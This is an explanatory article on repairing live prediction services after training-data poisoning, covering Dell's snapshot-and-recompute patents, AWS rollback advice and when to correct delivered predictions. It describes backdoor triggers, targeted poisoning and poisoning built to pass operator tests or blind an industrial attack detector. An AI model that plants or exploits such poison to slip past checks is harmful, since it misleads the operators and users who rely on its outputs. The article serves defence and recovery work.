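# Replacing the Predictions of a Poisoned Model with Those of a Model Trained on Secure Data

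## How poisoning reaches a live prediction service and what it leaves to repair

Data poisoning is tampering with a machine-learning model's training data so that the model makes errors the attacker wants. Services that keep learning after launch are especially exposed. A spam filter or fraud detector retrains on some of the inputs it receives, so anyone who can send it an input may be able to get data into its training set. An operator who discovers poisoning has to deal with both the faulty model in service and its past predictions, which people and programs may already have acted on.

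One remedy is to train a second model only on secure data, which the operator believes the attacker never touched, based on its date, its source or an inspection. This clean model replaces the poisoned one and can also recompute its past predictions. Dell holds several patents on the procedure. Firms have also had to correct large batches of wrong scores after accidents, which leave much the same backlog of predictions to fix.

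### A service that learns from its own inputs

Radar, the fraud scorer of the payments company Stripe, is an example of a live prediction service. When a customer enters a card number on a merchant's site, the service gathers what it holds about the payment, and a model turns this into a risk score. According to Stripe's *How we built it*, the decision takes less than 100 milliseconds. According to *Transaction risk prevention*, a page of Stripe's documentation, the model uses hundreds of risk factors and incorporates feedback when users mark payments as fraudulent. Payments that somebody has labelled therefore become training examples for a later model. The delay can be short, since Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0*, a press release about an earlier version, describes new models trained and evaluated daily. Nothing in these sources suggests that anyone has poisoned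 Radar.

*Managing artificial intelligence models to identify goals of malicious attackers* (2025), a Dell patent, describes the same loop in general terms. Its example is a model that detects from security-camera images whether a person is wearing a mask. The model first classifies an image, and the classification may set off a security alert. The image may later be added to the training data. The patent calls the inputs "ingest data", the predictions "inferences", those who rely on them "inference consumers", and a model trained on poisoned data "tainted". In plainer words, a stored input is the saved copy of what somebody asked the model about, a poisoned prediction is any output of a poisoned model, and a downstream user is the person, firm or program that acts on that output.

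An attacker can exploit the retraining loop without breaking into anything. In a Politecnico di Milano thesis on banking fraud detectors, Biarese points out that if a bank retrains its detector periodically, a fraud that slips past the detector also contaminates the training set. If nobody disputes the payment in time, the bank files it as legitimate, and the next model is trained to accept similar payments.

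Researchers disagree about how practical it is to poison a fraud detector. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) argues that fraud training sets are generally not available online, and that even many fraudsters working in parallel would struggle to inject enough transactions to matter, given how many a production system processes every day. In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) ran poisoning attacks against several state-of-the-art detectors on two real bank datasets, and their attack worked even with minimal knowledge of the target. An experiment on recorded data is weaker evidence than an incident at a bank, however. The two positions are also more compatible than they seem, because the volume of transactions probably does protect a detector against a general shift in its behaviour, but a fraudster only needs it to accept his own kind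 of payment.

Documented incidents come from other fields. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2, calls poisoning difficult to mount in the real world but gives three examples. In 2016, Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour. Someone also submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform so that the VirusTotal service would misclassify that family. All three attacks began after the system's release and relied on its continuous updates.

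Such an attacker can also adapt during training. ServiceNow's *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning* distinguishes a static adversary, who alters a dataset once before training, from a dynamic one, who watches the model update and chooses the next poisoned records in response. A dynamic attack is harder to clean up by removing records by date, because the poisoned records may be spread across many training rounds.

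### Three forms of poisoning, and why tests miss two of them

Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. They then classify the attacks by their effect.

Availability poisoning degrades a model's performance on all kinds of input. In an early attack on spam filters, researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words typical of legitimate mail, and a filter trained on it began to reject legitimate mail as well.

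Targeted poisoning changes the predictions on a few samples the attacker has picked. An attacker who controls the labels can do this by inserting a few mislabeled samples. A broader variant targets a whole subpopulation, which in the fraud case could be all payments from one region to one type of merchant.

A backdoored model behaves normally except on inputs that contain a pattern the attacker chose. In BadNets, the first such attack, from 2017, the designers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a target class. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. In a payment stream, the pattern might be an odd sequence of small purchases.

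Vassilev and colleagues observe that availability poisoning usually shows up in standard performance metrics because it causes a large drop. The other two forms, targeted and backdoor poisoning, can leave those metrics almost unchanged. Stripe puts fraud at about 1 in every 1,000 payments and wrongly blocked legitimate payments at 0.1%. At those rates, a scorer that catches 800 of the 1,000 frauds in a million payments misses 200 and wrongly blocks 999 good payments, so its accuracy is 99.880%. If a targeted attack gets 20 more frauds through, accuracy falls to 99.878%. Plain accuracy is a poor measure when fraud is rare, since a scorer that approved every payment would reach 99.9%. The share of frauds caught is more sensitive and drops from 80% to 78%. But chance alone moves that count by about 13 frauds in either direction, so an operator could easily mistake a loss of 20 for normal variation.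 A backdoor doesn't cause even this drop if no payment in the test set carries its trigger pattern.

Attackers can also design a poisoning attack to pass the operator's tests. *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (2023) considers an operator who periodically runs held-out data through the model and treats a marked change in its predictions as a sign that someone has swapped the model. The paper's poisoning scheme aims to produce exactly the expected predictions on that data.

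*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) studies a detector that predicts sensor readings, such as the water level in a tank, and compares them with the measured values. At each moment it computes a residual, the largest gap between prediction and measurement, and it raises an alarm only if every residual in a short window exceeds a threshold. By injecting readings before retraining, an attacker can train the detector to predict a particular false water level. When the attacker later fakes that level, a residual stays below the threshold and no alarm is raised, while the rest of the plant's operation looks much as before. An attacker who does not know the retraining schedule has to inject the readings repeatedly, and each injection must itself escape detection. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on such detectors as availability poisoning,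 but the boundaries between the forms are loose, and the effect on a single chosen attack looks targeted.

Hershkovitz (2026) notes in *Data Poisoning Primer* that poison can lie dormant until a crisis or a specific trigger activates it. An operator may then learn of the contamination from the harm it causes, long after the poisoned records arrived.

### From the first poisoned record to the last correction

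To see the order of events, suppose a service scores a million payments a day for fraud and retrains its model every night.

| Stage | Date | Consequence for the repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poison enters the training data | 1 March | Data from this date on are suspect |
| First poisoned prediction goes out | 2 March | The exposure window opens |
| The operator finds the contamination | 30 March, morning | The search for affected predictions can begin |
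| The operator withdraws the poisoned model | 30 March, noon | The exposure window closes |
| The clean model takes over | 31 March | Customers receive sound scores again |
| The operator corrects past predictions | April | Downstream users can review their decisions |

The exposure window runs from the first poisoned prediction to the withdrawal of the poisoned model. In this case it lasts 28 days and contains about 28 million poisoned predictions. If the attack lets through 20 extra frauds a day, only about 560 of those predictions are wrong because of the poison. Every poisoned prediction is suspect because of the model that made it, but most will turn out to be right, so a large part of the repair is finding the few that need correcting.

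The poison entered on 1 March, so an operator who selects secure data by date alone must train the clean model on data from before then, which are already a month old when the model takes over. Staleness is the accuracy a model loses because the world has changed since its training data were collected, and fraud changes fast. If nobody can establish when the first poisoned record arrived, the operator has to choose an earlier cutoff and accept more staleness. Selecting by source or inspection may recover some of the later data, but it risks letting poison back in.

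The service has no trustworthy model until a replacement takes over from the poisoned one. In the meantime, it can stop, fall back on cruder rules, or leave the poisoned model running, which lengthens the exposure window. *Managing artificial intelligence models to identify goals of malicious attackers* treats this gap largely as a problem of computing capacity, since machines busy with retraining cannot produce predictions. It proposes restoring the model from a snapshot, a saved earlier state.

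### New predictions and replacement predictions

The clean model makes new predictions for inputs that arrive after it takes over from the poisoned model. It can also make replacement predictions for inputs the poisoned model has already handled.

Restoring an old model changes the program that answers future requests, but the scores already delivered remain in merchants' order systems and banks' files, where they continue to have effects. In the Dell patent, restoration is therefore the first of several steps. After returning to an untainted model and updating it, the operator identifies the poisoned predictions, computes replacements, deletes the bad predictions and notifies downstream users. The operator may also quarantine the source of the poison.

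Those further steps require records that the operator must have kept before anyone suspected an attack. The records must show the inputs, which model version produced each prediction, and who received it. For a fraud scorer, the stored inputs must also include the risk factors as they stood at the time. A count of how often a card was used in the previous hour is useless if the service recomputes it a month later. According to the patent, an operator who can't tell affected predictions from unaffected ones may have to rerun the entire set of inputs.

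A replacement prediction can be useful even when it arrives too late to change the decision. *Managing impact of poisoned inferences on deployments of hardware to downstream consumers* (Ezrielev, Kushnir and Savir, 2026), another Dell patent, addresses the case where a customer has already received equipment chosen based on a poisoned prediction. The replacement prediction estimates what the customer should have received, and comparing that with what they did receive helps to decide whether to add hardware.

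### Tampered inputs are a different problem

Vassilev and colleagues separate attacks at training time from attacks on a deployed model. Evasion belongs to the second group, since the attacker alters the input, not the training data, so that a sound model misjudges it. The face-recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, some with masks and some with deepfakes. Training a model on secure data gives it no particular protection against a mask. If the operator reruns the stored input, it still contains the tampering, so the replacement prediction may repeat the error. Tampered inputs need other defences, such as PID-Piper, a system for robotic vehicles attacked through their sensors.

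Two kinds of attack involve both the training data and the live input. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and then uses it in the live input. A clean model helps because it never learned to connect the pattern with the attacker's chosen answer. Replacing Biarese's retrained fraud detector removes what it learned from the frauds that slipped through, but the trick that got the first of them past an unpoisoned detector may well work again.

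### Accuracy, latency and trust

Accuracy should be measured separately on two groups of inputs. On the inputs the attacker targeted, the clean model should be much more accurate than the poisoned one. On the rest, the poisoned model may have worked well, and a clean model trained on older or less data may do worse. A single average hides this difference. For fraud detection, the useful figures are the share of frauds caught and the share of legitimate payments blocked. Even these are incomplete, because often nobody finds out whether a blocked payment was fraudulent, so the replacement prediction can't be checked.

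Latency can mean the time to answer one request, which is under a tenth of a second at Stripe. It can also mean the time between withdrawing the poisoned model and switching to the clean one, or the time from a wrong prediction to its correction. An operator can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a standby model may take over at once while a month of wrong scores remains uncorrected.

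Trust means a downstream user's grounds for acting on a prediction. Hershkovitz sets a practical aim short of perfect trust in data, which is to know where the data came from, how they entered the system, how much confidence they deserve, and what to do when that confidence breaks down. For a merchant or a bank, this includes being told which past scores are suspect and having some reason to believe the new ones. That reason is only as good as the judgement that the training data are secure. If the operator dates the first poisoned record too late, the replacement predictions will also come from a poisoned model.

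## Dell's snapshot design: rebuilding a clean model and recomputing its predictions

Dell's design depends on saving a copy of the model before every update. When poisoned data are discovered, the operator returns to a copy saved before those data arrived, trains it on the rest of the data, and uses the result to recompute the predictions that the poisoned versions made. The design addresses data poisoning in the strict sense.

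Dell received US 12,175,008, *System and method for managing artificial intelligence models*, on 24 December 2024, according to the entry for its co-inventor *Tomer Kushnir* on the patent site Trea. The same entry lists ten Dell applications about AI models and poisoned training data, all published on 4 July 2024. *Managing artificial intelligence models to identify goals of malicious attackers* (US 12,489,798) followed on 2 December 2025, and its description covers the procedure from the first snapshot to the last notification. Its claims, which define what the patent protects, are narrower and concern identifying the attacker's goals. Dell's patents report no measured results, such as the accuracy of a rebuilt model or the length of a real recovery, so the figures in the worked example below are invented.

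### What a snapshot holds

In Dell's mask-recognition example, a shop's loss-prevention system receives the model's classifications. The first training pictures are labelled and might come from social media. The operator updates the model on a fixed schedule, when enough new data have accumulated, or when its accuracy drops below a threshold. Before each update, the operator takes a snapshot.

A full snapshot contains everything needed to rebuild the model as it was at the time, including its architecture and all its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). An incremental snapshot contains only what has changed, for example the weights that differ from those in the last full snapshot. Suppose the model has 100 million weights of 4 bytes each and the operator updates it every night. Thirty full snapshots take up 12 gigabytes. If each update changes only the 1 million weights of the last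 layer, one full snapshot and 29 incremental ones take up about half a gigabyte. Incremental snapshots save little space if training changes nearly every weight, as it often does in a neural network. They are also useless if the operator loses the full snapshot they refer to.

In *Managing artificial intelligence models to identify goals of malicious attackers*, a snapshot can hold, besides the model, a copy of the training data (or a pointer to an archive), a list of the data's sources, and an entry for each prediction. The entry identifies the input, the prediction and the downstream user who received it, and may add a time stamp and a confidence score. These entries let the operator trace predictions the model has already made, which an ordinary backup of the model does not allow.

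The operator also has to decide how long to keep old snapshots. Hershkovitz notes that poison can lie dormant. If the first poisoned picture arrived forty nights ago, thirty nights of snapshots contain no clean version, and the operator would have to train from scratch on whatever archived data still look safe.

### From the poisoned-data notice to a clean model

The repair starts with a notice, from the operator's own analysis or from outside, that training data were poisoned. In Dell's description, the notice may identify the poisoned data and their source, the model versions trained on them, the period of the poisoning, the affected predictions and the downstream users who received them. Few real notices would be that complete. For example, someone who spots a batch of doctored pictures can identify the pictures and perhaps their source, but the operator has to work out the rest from the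 snapshots.

In the mask example, the attacker takes a picture of a masked person and one of an unmasked person from the existing training data and splices parts of them into a new picture. Training on such pictures makes it harder for the model to tell masked faces from unmasked ones. Suppose the operator has trained version 10 of the model on 1 million images and adds 10,000 more every night. Over the next six nights, the added images include 500 spliced pictures. Versions 11 to 16 are each in use for a day before the operator discovers the spliced pictures, so the exposure window is six days.

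The operator finds the earliest version trained on poisoned data, version 11, and goes back to version 10, which Dell calls the "last known good" instance. A later version is no use even if its own nightly batch was clean, because each version is made by training the previous one further, so the poison's influence carries over.

Restoring version 10 leaves the spliced pictures in the data store, where the next update would use them again, so the operator purges them. Some services have to purge more than the attacker's own records. Dell's model takes in camera images without labels, but an operator who labels new images with the model's own answers will also have stored six days of genuine images whose labels came from a poisoned model and aren't secure data.

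Next, the operator trains version 10 on the six nightly batches it has not yet been trained on, leaving out the 500 spliced pictures. At 10,000 images an hour and one pass through the data, training on these 59,500 images takes about six hours. Training from scratch on all 1,059,500 images would take more than four days. The finished model then replaces version 16 in the service.

All this assumes the operator has found every poisoned picture. *Managing artificial intelligence models to identify goals of malicious attackers* describes a screening method called directed modification analysis, which compares pieces of each new picture with pieces of older training pictures. A new picture is suspect if one part matches an older picture while another part clearly differs from that picture. It is also suspect if its parts match two different older pictures, such as a half-masked face from one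 and a black hat from another. The operator can exclude suspect pictures or pass them to an expert.

The method targets poisoned data made from the model's earlier training data, and Dell concedes in the patent that it may miss other kinds. A genuine photograph with a false label contains no splice to detect. False alarms could also be a problem, because two genuine pictures from one fixed camera can show different people against the same background, which is close to the pattern that the screening flags as suspicious. The operator can set thresholds to allow for this, but Dell gives no error rates to help choose them.

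The labels of the two source pictures suggest the attacker's aim. This inference is the part of the design that the patent claims. If the labels match, the attacker probably wanted to strengthen an association that the model had learned. If they differ, as with a masked and an unmasked face, the attacker probably wanted to make the model worse at telling the two apart. The operator can then filter later data for more pictures of the same kind and flag their source as compromised.

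### Recomputing the answers of the poisoned versions

Once a clean model is available, the operator searches the snapshots of versions 11 to 16 for the predictions each version made. The operator warns the downstream users who received them, runs the stored inputs through the clean model, sends out the replacement predictions and deletes the old ones. Dell allows these steps in a different order or in parallel, so the operator can send the warnings before the replacements are ready. This order seems better when someone may still be acting on an old prediction.

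The patent is inconsistent about which model should recompute the predictions. One passage uses the retrained model, and another uses the last known good version, restored from the snapshot. In the example, version 10 could start as soon as the operator restores it, and its training data would be no more than about a week older than the inputs. The retrained model would be ready six hours later but would also be trained on that week's images. For masks, a week of staleness hardly matters, so the operator might as well start with version 10. Fraud changes faster, so it could be worth waiting six hours for the retrained model.

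Dell's mask example also departs from the general procedure at the last step. After retraining, the clean model classifies new video of the person, and the loss-prevention system receives the updated result. But video of the person without a mask today doesn't show whether last Tuesday's alarm was justified. To check that, the operator has to run Tuesday's image through the clean model.

Deleting the old prediction is also risky. If a guard stopped someone because of it, the shop may later have to explain what the guard saw on the screen. The operator also needs the old prediction to compare with the replacement, since a user hardly needs to review a decision when the two agree. Keeping the old prediction but marking it as withdrawn would serve both purposes. Even a quick correction does not undo actions people have already taken, such as shipping the equipment in the case that Ezrielev and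 colleagues address.

### What the operator must have logged

Each of the records that an operator must keep from the start supports a different step of the repair.

| Record | Use in the repair | Consequence if it is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stored input | Recomputing the prediction | The operator can warn users but cannot send a replacement |
| Model version behind each prediction | Separating poisoned predictions from sound ones | Sound predictions come under suspicion too |
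| Recipient of each prediction | Sending warnings and replacements | The operator can only make a general announcement |
| Training data used for each version | Finding the last good version | The operator must guess a cutoff or train from scratch |
| Source of the training data | Purging related data and blocking the source | Poison may return with the next update |

The stored inputs take up by far the most storage. At 50 images a second, the mask service makes 25.92 million predictions in six days. At 200 bytes each, the log entries for those predictions take up about 5 gigabytes. The images, at 100 kilobytes each, take up about 2.6 terabytes, or nearly 160 terabytes over a year. An operator who keeps the log entries but discards the images, whether to save space or because they show identifiable shoppers, can't recompute the predictions, because each entry contains only an identifier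 for its image.

Time stamps can show which model version made a prediction if only one version is in service at a time. If version 11 took over at midnight on Monday, every prediction from then until version 16 was withdrawn is suspect. In Dell's design, however, the store can hold any number of trained models, and the service picks one or more of them for each input. Two images that arrive in the same second may go to different models, one clean and one poisoned, and their time stamps won't show which model handled which image.

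The record of recipients names only the first recipient of a prediction. The loss-prevention system may have forwarded an alert to a guard, who may have called the police. Dell's notification goes to the system, and whether the correction also reaches the guard or the police depends on the shop's own records.

### Full or partial reversion

Going back to version 10 removes all the poison but requires repeating six nights of training. Dell has a patent and a pending application on choosing between this full reversion and a partial one that takes less work. Both appear in Prosecution Insights' *System and Method for Management of Inference Models Through Reversion*, a copy of the US patent office's correspondence on the application.

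In US patent 12,306,936, the system first calculates how much computation it would take to remove the influence of all the poisoned data. The user then selects a portion of those data on a screen, and the system calculates the computation needed to remove the influence of that portion alone and plans the reversion based on this second figure. In application 18/193,805, the screen shows the model's earlier versions on a bar in chronological order, including a clean recovery point and a later one that is still partly poisoned. The display can also mark the poisoned data on the bar and show the estimated computation and time for each reversion.

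Suppose that 100 of the 500 spliced pictures entered with version 11 and the other 400 with version 14. A full reversion goes back to version 10 and retrains on 59,500 images, which takes about six hours. A partial reversion goes back to version 13 and retrains on the last three batches without the 400 pictures, a total of 29,600 images, which takes about three hours. The partial reversion removes four-fifths of the poisoned pictures in half the time, but the first 100 still influence the resulting model.

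Whether this is worthwhile depends on the attack. If the poison degrades accuracy roughly in proportion to its quantity, removing four-fifths of it may restore most of the model's usefulness. But a small number of pictures may be enough to plant a backdoor, so the remaining 100 could leave it fully working. In either case the partly reverted model is still poisoned. The exposure window stays open while the model is in service, and if the operator uses it to recompute past answers, the new predictions will be poisoned too. Partial reversion therefore makes most sense as a stopgap for new requests during the full rebuild.

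In the claims quoted by Prosecution Insights, the screen shows how much computing a reversion needs and how long it takes, but gives no estimate of the errors that the remaining poison will cause. The marker for the poisoning depends on the poisoned data, and the number of poisoned pictures is a poor guide to the damage. An operator who saw only the computing and time figures would have a reason to choose the less demanding reversion but could not judge its risk. Testing the partly reverted model on trusted images before using it would provide some of the missing information, although a test set without the trigger would still miss a backdoor.

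The patent office rejected the application in a non-final decision on 28 January 2026, and Dell responded on 22 April. The examiner found the claims to be both an abstract idea and an obvious combination of earlier inventions, including a system for clearing models that contain confidential information, a tool for restoring databases to a chosen point, and an estimator of how long a restoration will take. The rejection concerns whether Dell can patent the idea, not whether it works. Restoring a model is only partly like restoring a database. A database restored to Monday's state contains only Monday's records, and an administrator can check them one by one. Nobody can check a model's weights that way, so confidence in version 10 depends on the record of what went into it.

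*Managing artificial intelligence models to identify goals of malicious attackers* also mentions the option to return to an already tainted version and "untrain" it later. It does not explain how, but researchers have since used saved checkpoints to erase unwanted data from a model, as the University of Maryland describes in *UMD Team Develops Precise “Undo Button” for AI Memory*.

### How long the backlog takes to clear

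Computing capacity, Dell's main concern, also determines how quickly the operator can replace the poisoned predictions. The replacement time can be found with a short calculation, which the patent does not include.

Let λ be the rate at which requests arrive, W the length of the exposure window, and μ the number of predictions the clean model can make per unit of time. When the clean model takes over, the poisoned versions have left a backlog of λW predictions. New requests keep arriving at the rate λ and take up that much of the capacity, which leaves μ − λ for the backlog. The time to clear it is therefore

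T = λW / (μ − λ)

The formula holds only if μ is greater than λ, because otherwise new requests leave the model no capacity for the old ones. It also assumes that the rates are steady and that the clean model is ready when the operator withdraws the poisoned one.

In the mask example, λ is 50 a second and W is six days, or 518,400 seconds, so the backlog is 25.92 million predictions. If the clean model can make 200 predictions a second, it has 150 a second left for the backlog and clears it in 172,800 seconds, or 48 hours.

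If only a fraction f of the backlog needs recomputing, the time falls to fλW / (μ − λ). If a tenth needs recomputing, the backlog is 2.592 million predictions and the work takes 4.8 hours. The operator needs a way to pick that tenth before running the clean model on any of it. Dell's later filings address this choice. One of their claims, discussed in another patent-office file on Prosecution Insights, covers letting a user continue with a poisoned prediction without being notified.

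Capacity matters even more than the size of the selection when the service has little to spare.

| Clean model's capacity (predictions a second) | Time for the whole backlog | Time for a tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 30 days | 3 days |
| 100 | 6 days | 14.4 hours |
| 200 | 48 hours | 4.8 hours |
| 500 | 16 hours | 1.6 hours |

An operator with only a fifth more capacity than normal traffic requires needs a month to correct six days of errors. Renting extra machines for a few days would shorten this considerably. The machines may also process stored inputs faster than live ones, because no one is waiting for each answer and the model can take the inputs in large batches.

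The formula leaves out the six hours of retraining. If the operator keeps the poisoned model running during that time, the exposure window grows by a quarter of a day, the backlog grows by 1.08 million predictions, and the clearing time rises from 48 to 50 hours. If the operator instead stops the service and queues the requests, the clean model has the same 1.08 million extra predictions to make and also needs 50 hours. But the shop then knows that it has no answers for those six hours, whereas it may have already acted on answers from the poisoned model. If there are enough machines to run the restored version 10 during the retraining, it can answer new requests, which avoids both poisoned answers and missing ones.

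New requests should normally go ahead of the backlog. If the service processed images strictly from oldest to newest, one arriving just after the changeover would wait behind all 25.92 million old ones, which take 36 hours at 200 a second. The wait would shrink gradually and disappear after 48 hours, but the 8.64 million new images that arrived in that time would have been delayed by about 18 hours on average, too long for a mask alert to be useful to a guard. Putting new requests first avoids this delay, but the last old prediction is then replaced after 48 hours instead of 36.

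The shop should recompute an old prediction ahead of the others if a pending decision depends on it, such as whether to ban a customer because of last week's alert. Otherwise the extra twelve hours probably do little harm, provided the users have already received a warning. These times cover only the computing, and the shop's staff still have to review the answers that changed, which may well take longer.

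### AWS's rollback advice

Operators are more likely to consult their cloud provider's guidance than a patent. AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats*, a guidance page for Amazon's cloud customers, covers the first half of Dell's repair. It recommends keeping versioned copies of both training data and models, so that an operator can quickly return to a known good version. It lists Amazon's model registry for storing the versions and its feature store for the data that the models use. It rates the risk of not having such protections as high.

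Much of the AWS page is about preventing poisoning. It advises operators to use only trusted sources, record who changed the training data and when, watch for unexpected shifts in the data, and compare each new model with earlier ones on the same test data before releasing it. During this comparison, AWS advises checking for declines in specific areas, which is more likely to reveal a targeted attack than checking overall accuracy.

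None of the page's eight recommended steps involves finding the affected predictions, recomputing them or telling anyone who received them, although the introduction acknowledges that poisoning can affect downstream decisions. The page also does not recommend retraining the restored model on the remaining data. An operator of the mask service who followed this advice would have version 10 back in service, perhaps within minutes, but the 25.92 million answers from the previous six days would remain unchanged.

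The feature store could help with part of the remaining work, since it keeps versions of the values a model uses. To recompute a past prediction, the operator would also need a log linking the prediction to the exact values used, the model version and the recipient. AWS's steps do not include such a log, so the operator would have to add it before an attack.

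## Dell's later patents: deciding which delivered predictions to correct

A clean model will rarely agree exactly with the poisoned one, even on inputs the attacker had no interest in. An operator who corrected every difference would make downstream users reopen decisions over changes that don't matter to them. Dell has filed several patent applications on when to correct a delivered prediction. They all address data poisoning in the strict sense. The figures in the examples below are invented.

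### A threshold on the difference

The simplest test is in US application 18/147,756. An examiner quotes parts of its claims in Prosecution Insights' *Managing Impact of Poisoned Inferences on Inference Consumers*, the patent-office file on a related application. The operator recomputes a delivered prediction with a clean model, as in Dell's snapshot design, and measures how much the new prediction differs from the old one. The operator acts to limit the damage only if the difference exceeds a threshold.

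This test doesn't reduce the computation, because the operator needs the replacement prediction before measuring the difference. It only reduces the number of corrections users have to deal with.

Whether it picks the right predictions to correct depends on how users turn predictions into decisions. Suppose a bank approves loans for applicants who score at least 640, and the operator of the scoring service corrects any score that changes by more than 20 points.

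| Applicant | Poisoned score | Replacement score | Difference | Loan decision | Result of the 20-point test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 638 | 643 | 5 | Refusal becomes approval | Left alone |
| B | 700 | 760 | 60 | Approval stands | Corrected |
| C | 655 | 630 | 25 | Approval becomes refusal | Corrected |
| D | 610 | 622 | 12 | Refusal stands | Left alone |

The test gets C and D right. But it leaves A without a loan that the clean model would have granted and sends the bank a correction for B that changes nothing. A threshold of 4 points would catch A, but the bank would then receive corrections for all four applicants. That threshold would still miss a change from 639 to 640.

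The difference test uses a fixed threshold, but the distance a score must move to change the decision varies from one applicant to the next. Let s be the poisoned score, s′ the replacement and c the cutoff. The test checks whether |s′ − s| is greater than a fixed number, whereas the decision changes only if one of the two scores is below c and the other is not. A refused applicant's score must rise by at least c − s, which is 2 points for A. An approved applicant's score must fall by more than s − c, which is 60 points for B. B's score rose by 60 points, so B would still be approved.

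An operator who knows the cutoff can therefore ignore the size of the difference and check whether the two scores fall on opposite sides of 640. But many operators won't know the cutoff, since a scoring service may serve one lender whose cutoff is 600 and another whose cutoff is 680. Lenders can also use a score for more than approval. If this bank charges 9% interest below a score of 720 and 7% at 720 or above, B pays about $200 a year too much on a $10,000 loan, and the correction is worth sending after all.

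A fixed threshold is useful for filtering out ordinary variation between models. Two clean models trained on slightly different data will also disagree by a few points. The operator can measure this variation by running two versions from before the attack on the same applications. If they typically differ by 8 points, A's move of 5 points is no evidence that the poison affected A's score. The clean model would still reverse A's refusal. But both scores are within 3 points of the cutoff, too close to decide the case on either one, so the bank would do better to have a loan officer read the application.

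### Comparing what two users did

In application 18/459,133, which Dell filed on 31 August 2023, the operator first establishes that a user has received a poisoned prediction, then finds a second model that makes the same type of prediction and a second user who relies on it. The operator estimates the impact on each user from what that user did with the predictions, and takes the difference as the impact of the poison. One of the narrower claims specifies that the operator believes the second model was clean when it made its predictions. In another, the operator measures the gap between the two users' actions.

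This method can catch a case that the difference test misses. If one bank refused applicant A and another bank, using a clean model, approved a very similar applicant, the actions differ even though the scores are only 5 points apart. The operator also doesn't have to rerun the stored input, so the method could help an operator who kept records of use but not the inputs.

Its weakness is that two users may differ for reasons unrelated to poisoning. One of Dell's claims concerns recommendations of products that both users sell. Suppose shop 1 receives poisoned recommendations and makes 20 sales per 1,000 visitors, while shop 2, with a clean model, makes 30. The measured impact is 10 sales, so the operator acts if the threshold is 5. But if shop 1 made only 22 sales per 1,000 visitors before the attack, when shop 2 already made 30, then 8 of the 10 missing sales are unrelated to the poisoning,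 and the remaining 2 are below the threshold.

Subtracting the earlier gap in this way is a standard precaution in economics, called difference-in-differences. The claims that Prosecution Insights reproduces don't require it. They do allow for requiring that both users put the predictions to the same type of use, which removes one source of error but doesn't account for differences in prices, stock or customers.

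Targeted poisoning might not reduce total sales, for instance if the attacker wanted shop 1 to recommend a particular fake product. An operator would have to compare sales of that product alone, and so would already have to know the attacker's goal.

### Leaving a poisoned prediction in use

If the measured impact is small, the main claim of 18/459,133 has the operator leave the prediction in use "without notifying the first inference consumer", even though the claim also requires the operator to have established conclusively that the prediction is poisoned. Dell added both requirements in an amendment during its dispute with the examiner, so they may reflect an effort to distinguish the claim from earlier inventions more than any view of how a service should treat its customers.

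A company may have good reasons not to correct every suspect prediction. In the earlier fraud example, the poison made only about one in 50,000 of the suspect predictions wrong. A merchant who received a separate warning for every suspect payment would soon stop reading the warnings, including the few that mattered. Many other wrong predictions can't be usefully corrected after the fact, such as a shop's product recommendation to someone who visited last week. Reopening a decision can also do harm, for instance if a bank withdraws a loan offer after the applicant has signed a contract to buy a car. And because of staleness, the replacement may sometimes be wrong and the original right.

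But the user knows what depended on the prediction, and can't judge the harm unless the operator tells it how the prediction was wrong. A bank may have saved a score in a customer's file to use in setting next year's credit limit, or used thousands of scores to train its own model. The operator would see neither use and might estimate the impact as almost nothing. It also has a reason to estimate low, since a notice can lead to complaints and claims for compensation, and a user who never hears of the poisoning can't challenge the estimate.

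In one of two relevant narrower claims, the user specifies the threshold. A bank that set it close to zero would get nearly every poisoned prediction remedied, and a shop that cared only about large losses could set it high. Saying nothing about predictions that fall below the threshold is much easier to defend when the user chose it, because the user has agreed to this in advance. But the main claim also covers an operator who picks the threshold alone.

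In the other narrower claim, neither user knows, while acting, whether its predictions are poisoned. This is reasonable during measurement, because a bank that knew a score was poisoned would handle it differently, and comparing its actions with another bank's would no longer show the effect of the poison. For a similar reason, doctors in drug trials often don't know which patients receive the drug. But this only justifies keeping users unaware during the period being measured, since telling them can't distort the estimate once the operator has it.

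Leaving aside any legal duty to notify, cost seems a much stronger reason not to review every prediction than not to disclose them. An operator who has already computed the replacements can send each user one file with the old predictions, the new ones and the dates, and let the user decide which to look at. The bank can sort that file by its own cutoff in seconds and find applicant A, whom the operator's 20-point test missed. Disclosure may alert an attacker who is also a customer, but that only justifies delaying it until the service is fixed.

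### Hardware chosen on a poisoned prediction

In US 12,626,160, the hardware patent granted on 12 May 2026, Ezrielev and colleagues measure the damage by how the delivered equipment performs.

Suppose a vendor uses a model to predict a customer's peak traffic and installs enough servers to handle it. Each server handles 400 requests a second. The poisoned model predicted a peak of 1,200 requests a second, so the vendor installed three servers. Given the same input, a clean version of the model predicts 2,000, which would have required five. Under one of the patent claims, the five servers reflect the customer's needs at the time of the poisoned prediction, as the vendor assesses them in retrospect. Later growth in the customer's business therefore doesn't count as damage from the poison.

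The vendor then compares how the two sets of equipment operate. At the peak, the three servers handle 1,200 requests a second and the five would have handled 2,000, a deviation of 800. The vendor can observe the three servers but has to estimate the performance of the five, so the deviation comes with a confidence score. The deviation and the confidence score make up the patent's "performance cost".

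The vendor checks the confidence score first. If the score is below its threshold, the vendor adds nothing, however large the deviation. Otherwise, the vendor compares the deviation with a second threshold and adds hardware only if the deviation meets it. This customer gets more equipment because the confidence score of 0.9 exceeds the threshold of 0.8 and the deviation of 800 exceeds the threshold of 200.

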